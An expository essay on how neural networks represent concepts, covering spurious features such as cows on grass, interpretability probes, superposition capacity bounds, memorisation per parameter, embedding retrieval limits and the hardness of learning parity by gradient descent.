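# What it takes for a learned model to represent a concept, and how much data that needs

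## What it means for a model to represent a concept

A machine learning model represents a concept when its internal states differ systematically between cases that fall under the concept and cases that do not. For example, a model that sorts chest scans by whether they show a tumour must respond internally to the two kinds of scan in different ways. If two scans leave it in the same state, it will give both the same answer, even if only one shows a tumour. Learning theorists study which distinctions a model can draw and how many examples it needs to learn them. Interpretability researchers look for these distinctions inside trained models, and philosophers dispute whether "representation" is the right word for what the researchers find. These fields often use the same words with different meanings, so the definitions have to come first.

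### Networks and training

An artificial neural network is a function made of many small units, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function (a common one turns every negative sum into zero). The units are arranged in layers. When the input is a photograph, the first layer takes in the brightness values of the pixels, each later layer takes in the outputs of the one before, and the last layer gives the answer. The units' outputs for a particular photograph are called activations. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations change with every photograph.

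Changing a network's weights changes the function it computes. The network's hypothesis class is the set of all functions it can compute under some setting of its weights.

Training searches that class using examples with correct answers and a loss function, which scores how wrong each output is. Gradient descent, the usual method, calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, moves all the weights a small step that way, and repeats. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, writes the goal as minimising the risk R(f) = E[L(f(X), Y)], where L is the loss and the average is over inputs X and answers Y from the training distribution, the probability distribution from which the training examples are drawn. The training distribution determines how often each kind of photograph appears in training, and the photographs users take next year may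 follow a different distribution.

The target concept is the distinction that the engineers want the system to draw, written as a function c. For a cow detector, c(x) = 1 if the photograph x shows a cow and c(x) = 0 if it does not. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, distinguishes a concept's extension, the collection of things it applies to, from its meaning, which includes inferences, for example that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. The function c specifies only the extension, and the labelled photographs used to train a network cover only part of it.

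### Four conditions

Suppose a company builds an app that marks farm photographs as "cow" or "no cow". In its 10,000 training photographs, nearly every cow stands in grass, and nearly every photograph without a cow shows a road or a yard. This pattern is a long-standing problem in image recognition. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) illustrates it with cows in pastures and camels in deserts, an example it credits to Beery and colleagues (2018), in which the background can predict the label without any causal connection to it. For the app to act on the concept "cow", the concept has to be expressible, learnable, encoded and used, and each condition can hold without the next.

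A concept is expressible if some setting of the model's weights computes it. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) defines a concept c as expressible when the class F contains a function f such that f(x) = c(x) for every input x. The definition requires only that f exist, not that there be a way to find it. Whether a concept is expressible depends on F. If F contained every function from photographs to yes or no, every concept would be expressible and the word would be useless. A network with a single unit, which can only add up weighted pixels, almost surely cannot express "cow", because a cow can be black or white and stand anywhere in the frame. A network with many layers probably comes close, though nobody can write out c for "cow" to check.

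Gradient descent may fail to find the right weights for a concept even when they exist. The standard example is parity, which means whether an odd number of switches in some fixed subset is on. According to *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026), networks whose size grows only in proportion to the number of switches can compute parity, yet gradient descent cannot learn the class of parities in polynomially many steps. This is a worst-case result, so gradient descent fails on some target in the class, even if it succeeds on most. *Mind The Gap* (2025) reports that researchers can compile a working algorithm directly into a network's weights, but ordinary training fails to find such solutions even for fairly simple problems. Training does seem able to find weights for "cow", since networks trained on varied photographs recognise animals well.

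A network encodes a concept only if an observer can read the concept's value off the activations. The company's network may not encode "cow" at all, even though the concept is learnable. Green alone predicts nearly all of these 10,000 labels, so training may end with activations that track green and little else. A cow on a beach and an empty beach would then produce similar activations in the layers that feed the answer.

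The condition is trivial unless the observer is limited. The pixels already determine whether there is a cow in the picture, so a powerful enough reader could recover "cow" from the input of any network. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, gives the retina as the classic case. The retina's signals carry an object's identity, but in a format that needs further processing to make it explicit. Researchers therefore usually allow only a simple reader such as a linear probe, a weighted sum fitted to the activations. A network can also encode a concept that none of its training labels named. Räz mentions an image classifier in which Bau and colleagues found an "airplane" detector, which the network had acquired while learning to classify airfields and hangars.

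Finally, the model's answer has to depend on the concept it encodes. If the company's network carries a clear signal for "cow" but its last layer puts nearly all the weight on green, the app will still miss the cow on the beach. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found about this state in networks trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The networks carried a signal for the bird, but the signal for the background outweighed it. When 95% of the training pictures, which were composites, showed the bird against its usual background, the network got 73.8% right on the combination of bird and background it classified least accurately. On test pictures with a plain grey background, it got 93.7% right on the type of bird it classified less accurately. When every training picture showed the bird against its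 usual background, accuracy was 38.4% on the worst combination and 94% on the worse type of bird against grey.

Those networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large general photo collection, so their bird features may have come from that earlier training. The same researchers saw a similar pattern on other images with networks trained from scratch. But when the easy cue predicted the label perfectly and the real object was much harder to recognise, the researchers could no longer recover the concept with high accuracy.

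Newer systems show the same split. Vision-language models answer questions about images in words. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors of two such models into those where the activations lacked the visual evidence and those where the evidence was present but did not lead to the right answer. It estimates that the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, with conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports a similar result for factual knowledge in three language models. A score computed from internal states ranked candidate answers better than any score computed from the outputs, with an average relative gap of 40%. Both results depend on tools that the researchers added to read the models' internal states, and such a tool may pick up information that the model itself cannot use.

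A model can also use information that probes barely recover. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models that count objects, in which researchers copied activations from one run into another to see whether the count changed. Copying activations at the objects' positions in the middle layers changed the count, although probes recovered little about it there. In the final layer, probes read the count easily, but copying had no effect. Accordingly, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to remove or change information and check whether later computation shifts as expected before claiming that a model uses it.

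### Adequate representation

A model represents a concept adequately when its internal states separate every case that the concept separates, in a form the model can use, across the conditions in which it will be used. Let D be the set of inputs the system will meet, h(x) the activations of some layer for the input x, and c(x) the correct label for x. There must be a function r, simple enough for the remaining layers to compute, such that r(h(x)) = c(x) for every x in D. If a cow and a horse produced identical activations, no r could tell them apart. If farmers will use the cow app on beaches, in snow and in dark barns, D includes photographs taken there. No real classifier is right on every input, so engineers have to decide how much error to tolerate, and they should decide this for D rather than for the training photographs.

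A concept with such a representation is encoded. It is also expressible, at least on D, because the network could compute r applied after h. But the trained network need not use the concept, since its own last layers may compute something other than r, as the waterbird classifier's did. Kirichenko et al. corrected that fault by retraining only the last layer on a small set of pictures in which background and bird type were uncorrelated, and matched or beat the best existing methods on standard tests.

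Some philosophers would not use the word "representation" until after the repair. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts three criteria from Harding (2023): the activations carry information about a property, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying the criteria to a task makes each finding less general. Baker and colleagues distinguish representation as information, as usable information and as information in use. They think the choice depends on one's purpose and do not consider the stricter notions more correct. Adequate representation is of the second kind, but it must also hold for every case in D. Leaving use out of the definition is practical because a network that lacks the concept needs a different remedy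 from one that has it but bases its answers on the grass.

### Test accuracy is a different measure

Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on examples held back from training, usually from the same source as the training data. Suppose the company tests its app on 1,000 photographs: 490 of cows on grass, 10 of cows elsewhere, 490 of roads and yards without cows, and 10 of fields without cows. A program that detects only grass gets 980 of these right, so it scores 98% without representing cows. Accuracy can be high even when a model is wrong about every member of a small group, but a model that adequately represents a concept has no such group inside D. Low accuracy can also be misleading, since the waterbird network that scored 38.4% on its worst group had good features for the birds.

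Räz points out that predictive success does not show that a model represents its target adequately, which philosophers had already noted about scientific models. Recent evidence for this comes from systems with high benchmark scores. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, ran three models on twelve benchmarks and blurred the images step by step. Substantial fractions of the answers stayed the same throughout and still earned credit, so part of the score came from answers that barely depended on the detail in the image.

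### One neuron per concept

According to Freiesleben (2023), a part of a model represents a learned concept if it becomes active when instances of the concept appear, and if removing or altering it removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. The paper, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, also reviews the evidence for the popular view that each concept is stored in its own neuron, such as a cow neuron, and finds that evidence weak.

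Much of the support for the picture comes from network dissection, Bau and colleagues' (2017) method of comparing the image region that most excites a unit with the region that human annotators marked as, say, an airplane. The score is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. Freiesleben notes that the method counts a unit as a detector if it scores at least 0.04, and that even the best examples shown reach only about 0.30. In ResNet, a widely used image network, only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit, while "airplane" matched 37. In follow-up work, removing units caused an average loss of around 8% on the affected class, with one extreme case of 50%. Freiesleben expects that removing all 37 airplane units would also do little damage, but that is a guess, and units that can substitute for one another might matter a great deal together.

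Training experiments support the review's conclusion. Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training objective that discourages units from responding to only one class, and found that this could improve performance, while encouraging such units reduced it. Hu and colleagues are less dismissive of single units, because Bau and colleagues (2020) found some that changed a model's behaviour when manipulated. They would treat the single neuron as a hypothesis to test in each case, alongside alternatives such as directions that run across many neurons. Whether a model adequately represents a concept does not depend on the outcome of these tests, since the readout r may use thousands of units at once.

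Freiesleben thinks that networks learn some human concepts and some that people do not use. Features learned on one task often work well on another, which suggests that they are not all accidents of the data set. But noise too faint for a person to notice can make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon, and a network may recognise sweaters by a typical texture that people ignore.

### Whether the parts stand for anything

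The word "representation" has a functional sense, in which an internal state counts if it has identifiable effects on behaviour, and a relational sense, in which a model stands for something in the world as a scale model stands for a bridge. Deep networks plainly have representations in the functional sense. In the relational sense, Duede grants that a whole network represents its target, because its inputs and outputs denote real quantities, but sees no good reason to believe that its units, weights or layers stand for parts of that target. On this view, deep models are highly idealized. One argument for it is that layers compose functions, which is not the same as composing concepts. Another is that adding one training example, or just retraining, changes what every unit contributes, so any content a unit seemed to have would be an accident of the training run.

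Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, also regards ML models as highly idealized but draws a milder conclusion. On the view Sullivan defends, representation doesn't require resemblance, but it does require a key that translates facts about the model into claims about the world. Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation resembles no real city, yet it supports true inferences about real cities. A colour-inverted photograph of Obama supports the same inferences about him as the ordinary one, for anyone who knows how to convert it. Some of the network's low-level internals may still represent nothing, and the key may be unknown.

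The two are closer than they sound, since neither requires individual units to have meaning. Duede's argument from accident has held up in part. Hu and colleagues cite findings that separately trained sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into candidate features, differ in the individual features they find but reproduce the subspaces those features occupy. They also cite work in which the algorithms inside networks stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the components that carried them out changed. So there is some stable structure, at a coarser level than the unit. The definition of adequate representation is functional and doesn't require settling the relational question. Still, the doubts are a reason not to label a unit based on a few pictures. Räz warns that what looks like an airplane detector may respond to shiny tubes with bars across them.

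Three questions apply to any system and any concept. Can a model of this size and design represent the concept? How much training data does it need to learn the concept, and how varied must that data be? If it has learned the concept, what can we conclude about how the system will behave?

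## What a network of a given size can express

A network's size limits which concepts it can express. The smallest network, a single unit, cannot express exclusive-or, the rule that controls a stairwell light with one switch at the bottom of the stairs and one at the top. The light is on when exactly one switch is up.

### One unit and one hidden layer

Let x₁ and x₂ stand for the two switches, with 1 for up and 0 for down. A single unit outputs yes when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0, where w₁ and w₂ are its weights and b is a constant called the bias. The output must be no when both switches are down, so b ≤ 0. It must be yes when only one switch is up, so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. Adding these two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and since b ≤ 0, w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 as well. The unit therefore also outputs yes when both switches are up, which is wrong, so no choice of weights and bias gives the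 right output for all four switch settings.

Two hidden units solve the problem. Let ReLU(z) be z when z is positive and zero otherwise. One hidden unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and the other computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The output is the first value minus twice the second, which is 0 with both switches down, 1 with one switch up, and 2 − 2 = 0 with both up.

One hidden layer turns out to be enough for far more than stairwell lights. The universal approximation theorem concerns networks of the form g(x) = Σ vᵢ σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), in which each of N hidden units applies a fixed function σ to a weighted sum of the inputs, and the output is a weighted sum of the results. For every continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and for every tolerance ε > 0, there are a number N and a setting of the weights such that g(x) is within ε of f(x) everywhere on that set. Cybenko proved this in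 1989 for S-shaped σ. Leshno, Lin, Pinkus and Schocken proved in 1993 that any continuous σ will do unless it is a polynomial, so ReLU qualifies. With a single input it is easy to see why. Each ReLU unit adds one kink to a straight line, and a line with enough kinks can follow any curve closely. (A yes-or-no concept jumps between 0 and 1, so strictly the theorem covers a smoothed version of it, which may be off close to the boundary.)

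The theorem sets no upper limit on N. A crude network for a concept defined over n switches has one hidden unit for every pattern of switches that should get a yes, which can mean something like 2ⁿ units. Many concepts have much smaller solutions, but a counting argument shows that most do not. With 37 switches there are about 137 billion patterns, and a concept assigns yes or no to each, so there are about 2 to the power of 137 billion concepts. A network with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has 112 billion bits, so it has at most 2 to the power of 112 billion settings. Whatever its design, it can express only a vanishingly small fraction of the concepts on 37 switches. The argument doesn't rule out any particular concept, and the ones people care about are presumably far more regular than a random list of yeses and noes, though the theorem doesn't establish this.

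The theorem also gives neither a method for finding the right weights nor the number of labelled photographs needed to determine them.

### Fixed depth and written steps

A deployed language model stays the same size whatever the problem. Almost all language models are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keep a vector of numbers for each token, and update all the vectors in parallel, layer by layer. A transformer with 80 layers performs 80 rounds of updates before it produces the next token, whether the text has ten tokens or ten thousand.

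Suppose a model is given a long list of swaps among five cups in a row and has to give the final order at once. The obvious method carries out the swaps in turn, which takes as many steps as there are swaps. To learn whether a shallower method exists, complexity theorists study circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve when the number of gates grows only polynomially with the length of the input. The gates may take any number of inputs, and they include majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

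Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that TC⁰ circuits can simulate any transformer of fixed depth if the precision of its numbers grows at most logarithmically with the length of the text. Barrington's 1989 theorem implies that the cup problem is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰. If such a transformer could solve the cup problem for lists of every length, the two classes would be the same. Most complexity theorists believe that they differ, but nobody has proved it, so the limit on transformers is conditional. Parity is in TC⁰, and networks' trouble with it comes from training.

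The limit also concerns lists of unbounded length, while real lists are finite. A model could combine neighbouring pairs of swaps into single rearrangements, then combine those in pairs, and so on, covering 1,024 swaps in ten rounds. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) showed that a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can solve a family of problems that includes tracking the cups. An 80-layer model may therefore have more than enough layers for any list that a person would type in. The circuit results don't give a length at which a particular model must fail.

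A model can get round the limit more directly by writing out intermediate steps. If it writes down the order of the cups after each swap, each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass through the layers, so writing a thousand tokens gives it a thousand passes. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Zhiyuan Li, Hong Liu, Denny Zhou and Tengyu Ma, 2024) proves that a transformer of constant depth that writes T steps can solve any problem that Boolean circuits with T gates can solve. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in the same year that with polynomially many steps, and a slight generalisation of the usual architecture, transformers solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. So whether a language model can express a concept depends partly on whether it may write before it answers. These results cover only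 what a transformer can express, and a trained model may still write the wrong steps.

### Fixed width and the documents a search can return

A network's width also limits what it can express, and embedding-based search is a simple example. A model turns each document and each query into a single vector of d numbers, called its embedding. A document's score for a query is the dot product of their two vectors, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. The search engine returns the documents with the highest scores. The set of documents relevant to a query is a small concept, and for every query, the embeddings have to give the documents in that set higher scores than all the others.

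Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, relate the embedding dimension a retrieval task needs to a quantity called sign-rank. The correct answers form a table M with one row per query and one column per document, where +1 means relevant and −1 means irrelevant. The sign-rank of M is the smallest rank of any table of real numbers whose entries have the same signs as those of M. Rank matters because a table of dot products between d-dimensional vectors has rank at most d. The dimension needed to rank every relevant document above every irrelevant one for each query is either the sign-rank of M or one less. Tables of arbitrarily high sign-rank exist, so for every d there is some collection of queries and documents that d-dimensional embeddings cannot rank correctly, whatever the training data.

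Weller and colleagues qualify this result in an appendix. If each query has at most k relevant documents, a construction from 1985 shows that the sign-rank is at most 2k, however many documents there are. With unlimited numerical precision, four numbers per document would then be enough to return any pair out of a million documents. People often leave out this qualification when they claim that, for a fixed dimension, some pairs or triples of documents can never rank highest.

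The case of one relevant document per query shows the practical problem. If a million documents are spaced evenly around a circle, which takes two numbers per document, and each query points straight at its document, the right document always scores highest. But its nearest neighbour scores about 0.00000000002 less, a difference that 32-bit arithmetic can't resolve. The current version of the main theorem therefore requires a margin between the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents. With that margin, a fixed dimension does make some sets of documents impossible to retrieve.

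To find where the limit takes effect, the same researchers removed language from the problem and used gradient descent to adjust the query and document vectors directly on the test cases. They required a query to retrieve each possible pair of documents, and added documents until the optimisation failed. With 4 dimensions it failed at 10 documents, with 12 at 47, and with 45 at 626. A cubic curve fits these points closely and gives about 4 million documents at 1,024 dimensions, but that extrapolates far beyond the data, which stop at 45 dimensions. The failure points also depend on the optimiser, since the 1985 construction shows that exact solutions exist for larger numbers of documents.

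The researchers then built a test, LIMIT, with 50,000 documents, each a short description of what one person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes apples?" Two people fit each query. All the correct answers come from the same 46 people. That is the smallest group with enough pairs (1,035) to give each query a different one, so the queries use nearly every pair. A smaller version of the test contains only those 46 people's documents. Recall@100 is the percentage of relevant documents that appear in the first 100 results, and recall@2 is the percentage in the first two.

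| System | How it stores a document | Recall@100, 50,000 documents | Recall@2, 46 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake Arctic | one vector | 3.3 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3 Embed | one vector | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| E5-Mistral | one vector | 8.3 | 29.5 |
| Gemini Embed | one vector | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| GritLM | one vector | 12.9 | 38.4 |
| Promptriever | one vector | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | many vectors | 54.8 | 83.5 |
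| BM25 | word counts | 93.6 | 97.8 |

Dimension can't fully explain the low scores on such simple questions. The optimisation experiment showed that vectors with 12 dimensions can handle all pairs of 46 documents, but models with up to 4,096 dimensions failed on the 46-document version. Further training of one embedding model on similar queries raised its recall@10 on the full test only to 2.8, while training it on the test queries themselves raised it above 98 at every size from 32 dimensions up. A text model can therefore produce suitable embeddings for this test, but ordinary training doesn't result in them.

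BM25, a method that matches words, in effect gives every word its own dimension. It loses nearly 90% of its score when synonyms replace the words in the documents. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro read all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries together and got every answer right. It could compare a query with the full text of a document, so it didn't have to represent each document with one vector that worked for every possible query.

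### Many features in one layer

A layer inside a network resembles a document embedding because many later computations have to use the same vector of activations. Interpretability researchers call each property that the activations encode a feature, and language models seem to have a great many features. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) recounts that researchers found about twelve million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, and thought it likely that the total was orders of magnitude higher. Even the twelve million they found exceeds the number of neurons in any layer.

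The proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, along overlapping directions. A reading along one feature's direction then also picks up some of every other active feature whose direction isn't at right angles to it, which researchers call interference. Superposition can still work because features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. For example, a sentence about cows is unrelated to most of the features in a language model.

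How much a layer holds depends on how it is read. In the smallest case, one neuron stores two features, f₁ and f₂, which are never negative, as the single number h = f₁ − f₂. When only the first feature is active, h equals f₁, and when only the second is active, h equals −f₂, so ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) recover both. They fail only when both features are active together, which is rare if both are rare. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that as the features become sparser, the ReLU reader explains nearly all of the variance in each, whereas every linear reader leaves at least half of it unexplained.

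Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, turn this into a theorem about any number of features. Let z be the list of the values of m features, each between −1 and 1, of which at most k differ from zero. The layer has d neurons and stores the features linearly, so its activations are Az, where each column aᵢ of the matrix A is the direction of one feature. A linear probe bᵢ should then recover feature i to within ε for every such z. Its reading is

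zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ),

where the sum is the interference. The theorem states that d = O(k² log m) neurons are enough, and that at least of order (k²/log k) · log(m/k) are necessary, with constants that depend on ε. If the reader may be non-linear, classical results on compressed sensing bring the requirement down to O(k log(m/k)). The reader in that case searches among all feature lists that would produce the observed activations and picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum.

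The proof that k² log m neurons suffice uses random vectors, and it is short enough to work through with numbers. Give every feature a direction whose d entries are +1/√d or −1/√d, each settled by a coin toss, and use the same vector as its probe. Each direction then has length 1. The dot product of two different directions is an average of d random signs, so it is usually close to zero, and the chance that it exceeds some μ in absolute value is at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs. The chance that any pair exceeds μ is therefore below m²·exp(−dμ²/2), and if this is less than 1, some outcome of the coin tosses keeps every pair below μ. At most k active features interfere with any reading, so setting μ = ε/k keeps the total error under ε. Solving for m gives

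m < exp(dε²/4k²).

For d = 4,096 neurons and ε = 0.5, the right-hand side is exp(256/k²), which falls very fast as k grows.

| Features active at once | Features the guarantee covers with 4,096 neurons |
|---|---|
| 3 | about 2.3 trillion |
| 4 | about 8.9 million |
| 5 | about 28,000 |
| 6 | about 1,200 |
| 10 | about 13 |

With 10 features active, the guarantee covers about 13 features, although a layer with one neuron for each feature would hold 4,096 without any interference. The guaranteed number is this small because of the proof method, and it isn't an estimate of what the layer can hold. The trend is still real, because the lower bound shows that any linear scheme needs a width that grows almost as fast as the square of k. Garg and colleagues extend the lower bound to probes with a bias and an activation function, so it also applies to a single ReLU unit.

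The theorem requires a small error on every combination of k active features, including the one in which all the interference points the same way. ReLU helped a great deal in the two-feature example because errors on rare combinations were acceptable there. For random combinations, the interference mostly cancels. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, put its typical size at about √(k/d), which is 0.05 for 10 active features and 4,096 neurons, a tenth of the 0.5 tolerance. With 100 active features it is about 0.16. If the interference follows a bell curve, roughly one reading in 700 is then off by more than 0.5, which means over a thousand false readings per input in a layer that stores a million features.

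The choice between the worst case and the typical case matters to someone who has to vouch for a system, because an adequate representation has to hold for every input the system will meet, including combinations of features that are rare in training. A layer could represent "cow" reliably in ordinary farm photographs but fail to do so in a cluttered one where many other features are active.

Features in real data are also correlated, which neither calculation accounts for. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. Words that tend to occur together received similar directions, and the interference between them helped. For example, an active "December" raised the reading for "Christmas", usually correctly. The directions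 for the twelve months formed a circle, as researchers had already seen in language models. The effect was strongest when the layer was narrow or when training penalised large weights.

Correlation lets a narrow layer hold more than the theory of independent features predicts, but this depends on the correlations staying as they were in training. Prieto and colleagues point out that when inputs have different correlations, the interference no longer lines up properly with the signal. In the cow app, a layer that saves space by letting "grass" raise "cow" would detect cows well in pastures but give a weaker reading for a cow on a beach.

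The theorem also implies that the direction that stores a feature can differ from the probe that reads it. A probe for "cat" has to be at right angles to the direction that stores "happy", but the directions that store "cat" and "happy" may overlap heavily. Garg and colleagues construct cases in which all the storage directions point almost the same way and linear probes still recover every feature. Similar storage directions are therefore weak evidence that a network confuses two concepts.

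### Computing with stored features

A network has to store features, and each layer also has to compute new features from old ones. For example, "cow in snow" is active when "cow" and "snow" are both active. Adler and Shavit ask how many such combinations a network can compute when both its inputs and its outputs are in superposition. The network must compute m′ features, each the logical "and" of two input features, with only a few inputs active at a time.

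The lower bound comes from counting, like the argument about 37 switches. Each list of m′ pairs needs a different setting of the weights, and there are so many possible lists that specifying one takes on the order of m′ log m′ bits. A layer that connects n neurons to n others has n² weights. If each weight contributes a fixed number of bits and the number of layers is fixed, then n² must be at least of order m′ log m′, so n neurons can compute at most of order n²/log n features. The bound doesn't depend on the activation function or on how the neurons connect, and it still holds if the network may err on some inputs. But it applies to families of tasks such as pairwise "and", and other computations could need fewer neurons.

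For 4,096 neurons, n²/log n is about 2 million. The theorem leaves a constant factor open, so this figure is only an order of magnitude, but it is far below the 2.3 trillion features that the same number of neurons can store when 3 features are active at once. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that computes m′ pairwise "ands" exactly with on the order of √m′ · log m′ neurons, so the lower bound is nearly the best possible. Adler and colleagues later found one of the techniques from this construction in small networks trained in the ordinary way.

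Li and colleagues get a much more generous figure than Adler and Shavit, but they count only the width of the stored vector and use a separate unit to compute each output. They show that a width of between about 2k log m and 16k log m is enough to compute all of the roughly m²/2 pairwise "ands" of m features. The constant depends on how they set the biases and on whether they require the expected number of errors to vanish or only that all outputs be correct with high probability. Adler and Shavit require the results to fit back into a narrow layer, which a deep network has to do if the next layer is to use them, so their bound is more relevant to the inside of a language model.

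### Bits per parameter

If the number of weights limits how many features a network can compute, it should also be possible to measure how much information each weight holds. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this by training language models from scratch on invented biographies. They generated up to 20 million people with random names, birth dates, birth cities, universities, majors and employers, and wrote these facts as English sentences. Because the facts are random, the number of bits needed to store them can be calculated exactly. A birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities takes about 16 bits, and all of one person's attributes together take about 47. They then used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

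After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, where an exposure is one appearance of the fact in training, usually in new wording. This figure barely changed with the model's size and shape or the kind of fact. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. The models could use what they had stored, for example to answer questions about a person's birthday after some further training. Rounding each trained weight to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

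Junk text in the training data reduced capacity more. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 if the facts were seen 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 if they were seen 1,000 times. Putting a special marker before the useful text, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, reduced the twentyfold loss to a twofold one.

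Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, obtained a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on strings of random tokens and measured how many fewer bits it took to encode all the training strings using the trained model than using only knowledge of the process that generated them. They increased the amount of data until this difference stopped growing and called the maximum the model's capacity. Models with 16-bit weights averaged 3.51 bits per parameter and models with 32-bit weights 3.83, so doubling the precision increased capacity by only about 9%.

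The two figures differ at least partly because they count different things. In a random string every token is new information, and any token that the model makes more predictable counts toward its measured capacity. The biographies consist mostly of ordinary sentence patterns, which take up capacity but aren't counted, and the model has to recognise the same fact in many wordings. Morris and colleagues also took a maximum over data sets of different sizes. Neither study separates these causes, and I wouldn't treat either number as a universal constant.

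A model with 7 billion parameters would store 7 billion bits, or about 0.9 gigabytes, at 1 bit per parameter, 1.75 gigabytes at 2 bits, and about 3.2 gigabytes at 3.6 bits. Its weights take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, so at 2 bits per parameter the model would have room for both. However, its training would have to include each fact about 1,000 times, and much of what people write appears far less often. These figures also assume that rates measured on smaller models hold at this size.

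Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, found that the width very small transformers need to learn a set of random facts grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They trained models on between 45 and 49,920 random facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France), with up to 40,000 exposures per fact and an extensive search for good training settings, and looked for the narrowest model that learned every fact. They dispute the assumption that capacity grows in proportion to size, and attribute the linear growth in earlier studies to training that was too short and too poorly tuned.

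The result is about width and is consistent with a limit on how many bits a network can store. The researchers count the embedding table, which holds one vector for every entity and relation, separately from the rest of the model, and in their experiments that table grows with the number of facts. Random facts can't be compressed, so the weights have to store all of their information, and the table is the obvious place for it. But the finding suggests that earlier studies underestimated what the layers above the table can do with long enough training. It is still unclear whether the same holds for models with billions of parameters, since training on every fact 40,000 times would be infeasible at that scale.

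## Why training can miss a concept that the network could express

Each step of gradient descent depends only on the gradient, a list of slopes that show how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. Gradient descent never compares distant settings of the weights, so it reaches a good one only if the slopes along the way lead there.

In the cow app, brown patches are presumably more common in photographs of cows, so weights that respond even weakly to brown lower the loss a little, and later steps can improve on them. Responding to green lowers the loss even faster. Other concepts don't allow this kind of partial progress, and the best-studied example is parity.

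### Hidden parities

In a parity problem with d switches, each setting of the switches is labelled by whether an odd number of those in a fixed subset are up. The learner sees random settings of all d switches with their labels and has to work out which switches are in the subset.

Any two different subsets give the same answer on exactly half of all settings. Suppose one subset is switches 1 and 2 and the other is switches 2 and 3. Switch 2 counts in both, so the answers agree only when switches 1 and 3 are in the same position, which happens in half of the settings. A guess that is wrong by one switch is therefore no more accurate than a coin toss.

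To see what this does to the gradient, write the correct answer as h(x) = +1 or −1, the network's output as p(x), and the loss as ½(p(x) − h(x))². Averaged over all inputs, the gradient is

E[p(x)∇p(x)] − E[h(x)∇p(x)],

where ∇p(x) is the list of slopes of the output with respect to the weights. The first term is the same whatever the target. Only the second depends on the hidden subset, and it measures how the target's answers correlate with the slopes of the output. Different parities are uncorrelated with one another, so they behave like perpendicular axes. By the same reasoning as in Pythagoras's theorem, the squared correlations of any one function with all 2ᵈ parities add up to at most that function's own mean square. If G² is the mean squared length of ∇p(x), the squared length of the second term, averaged over all possible targets, is at most G²/2ᵈ.

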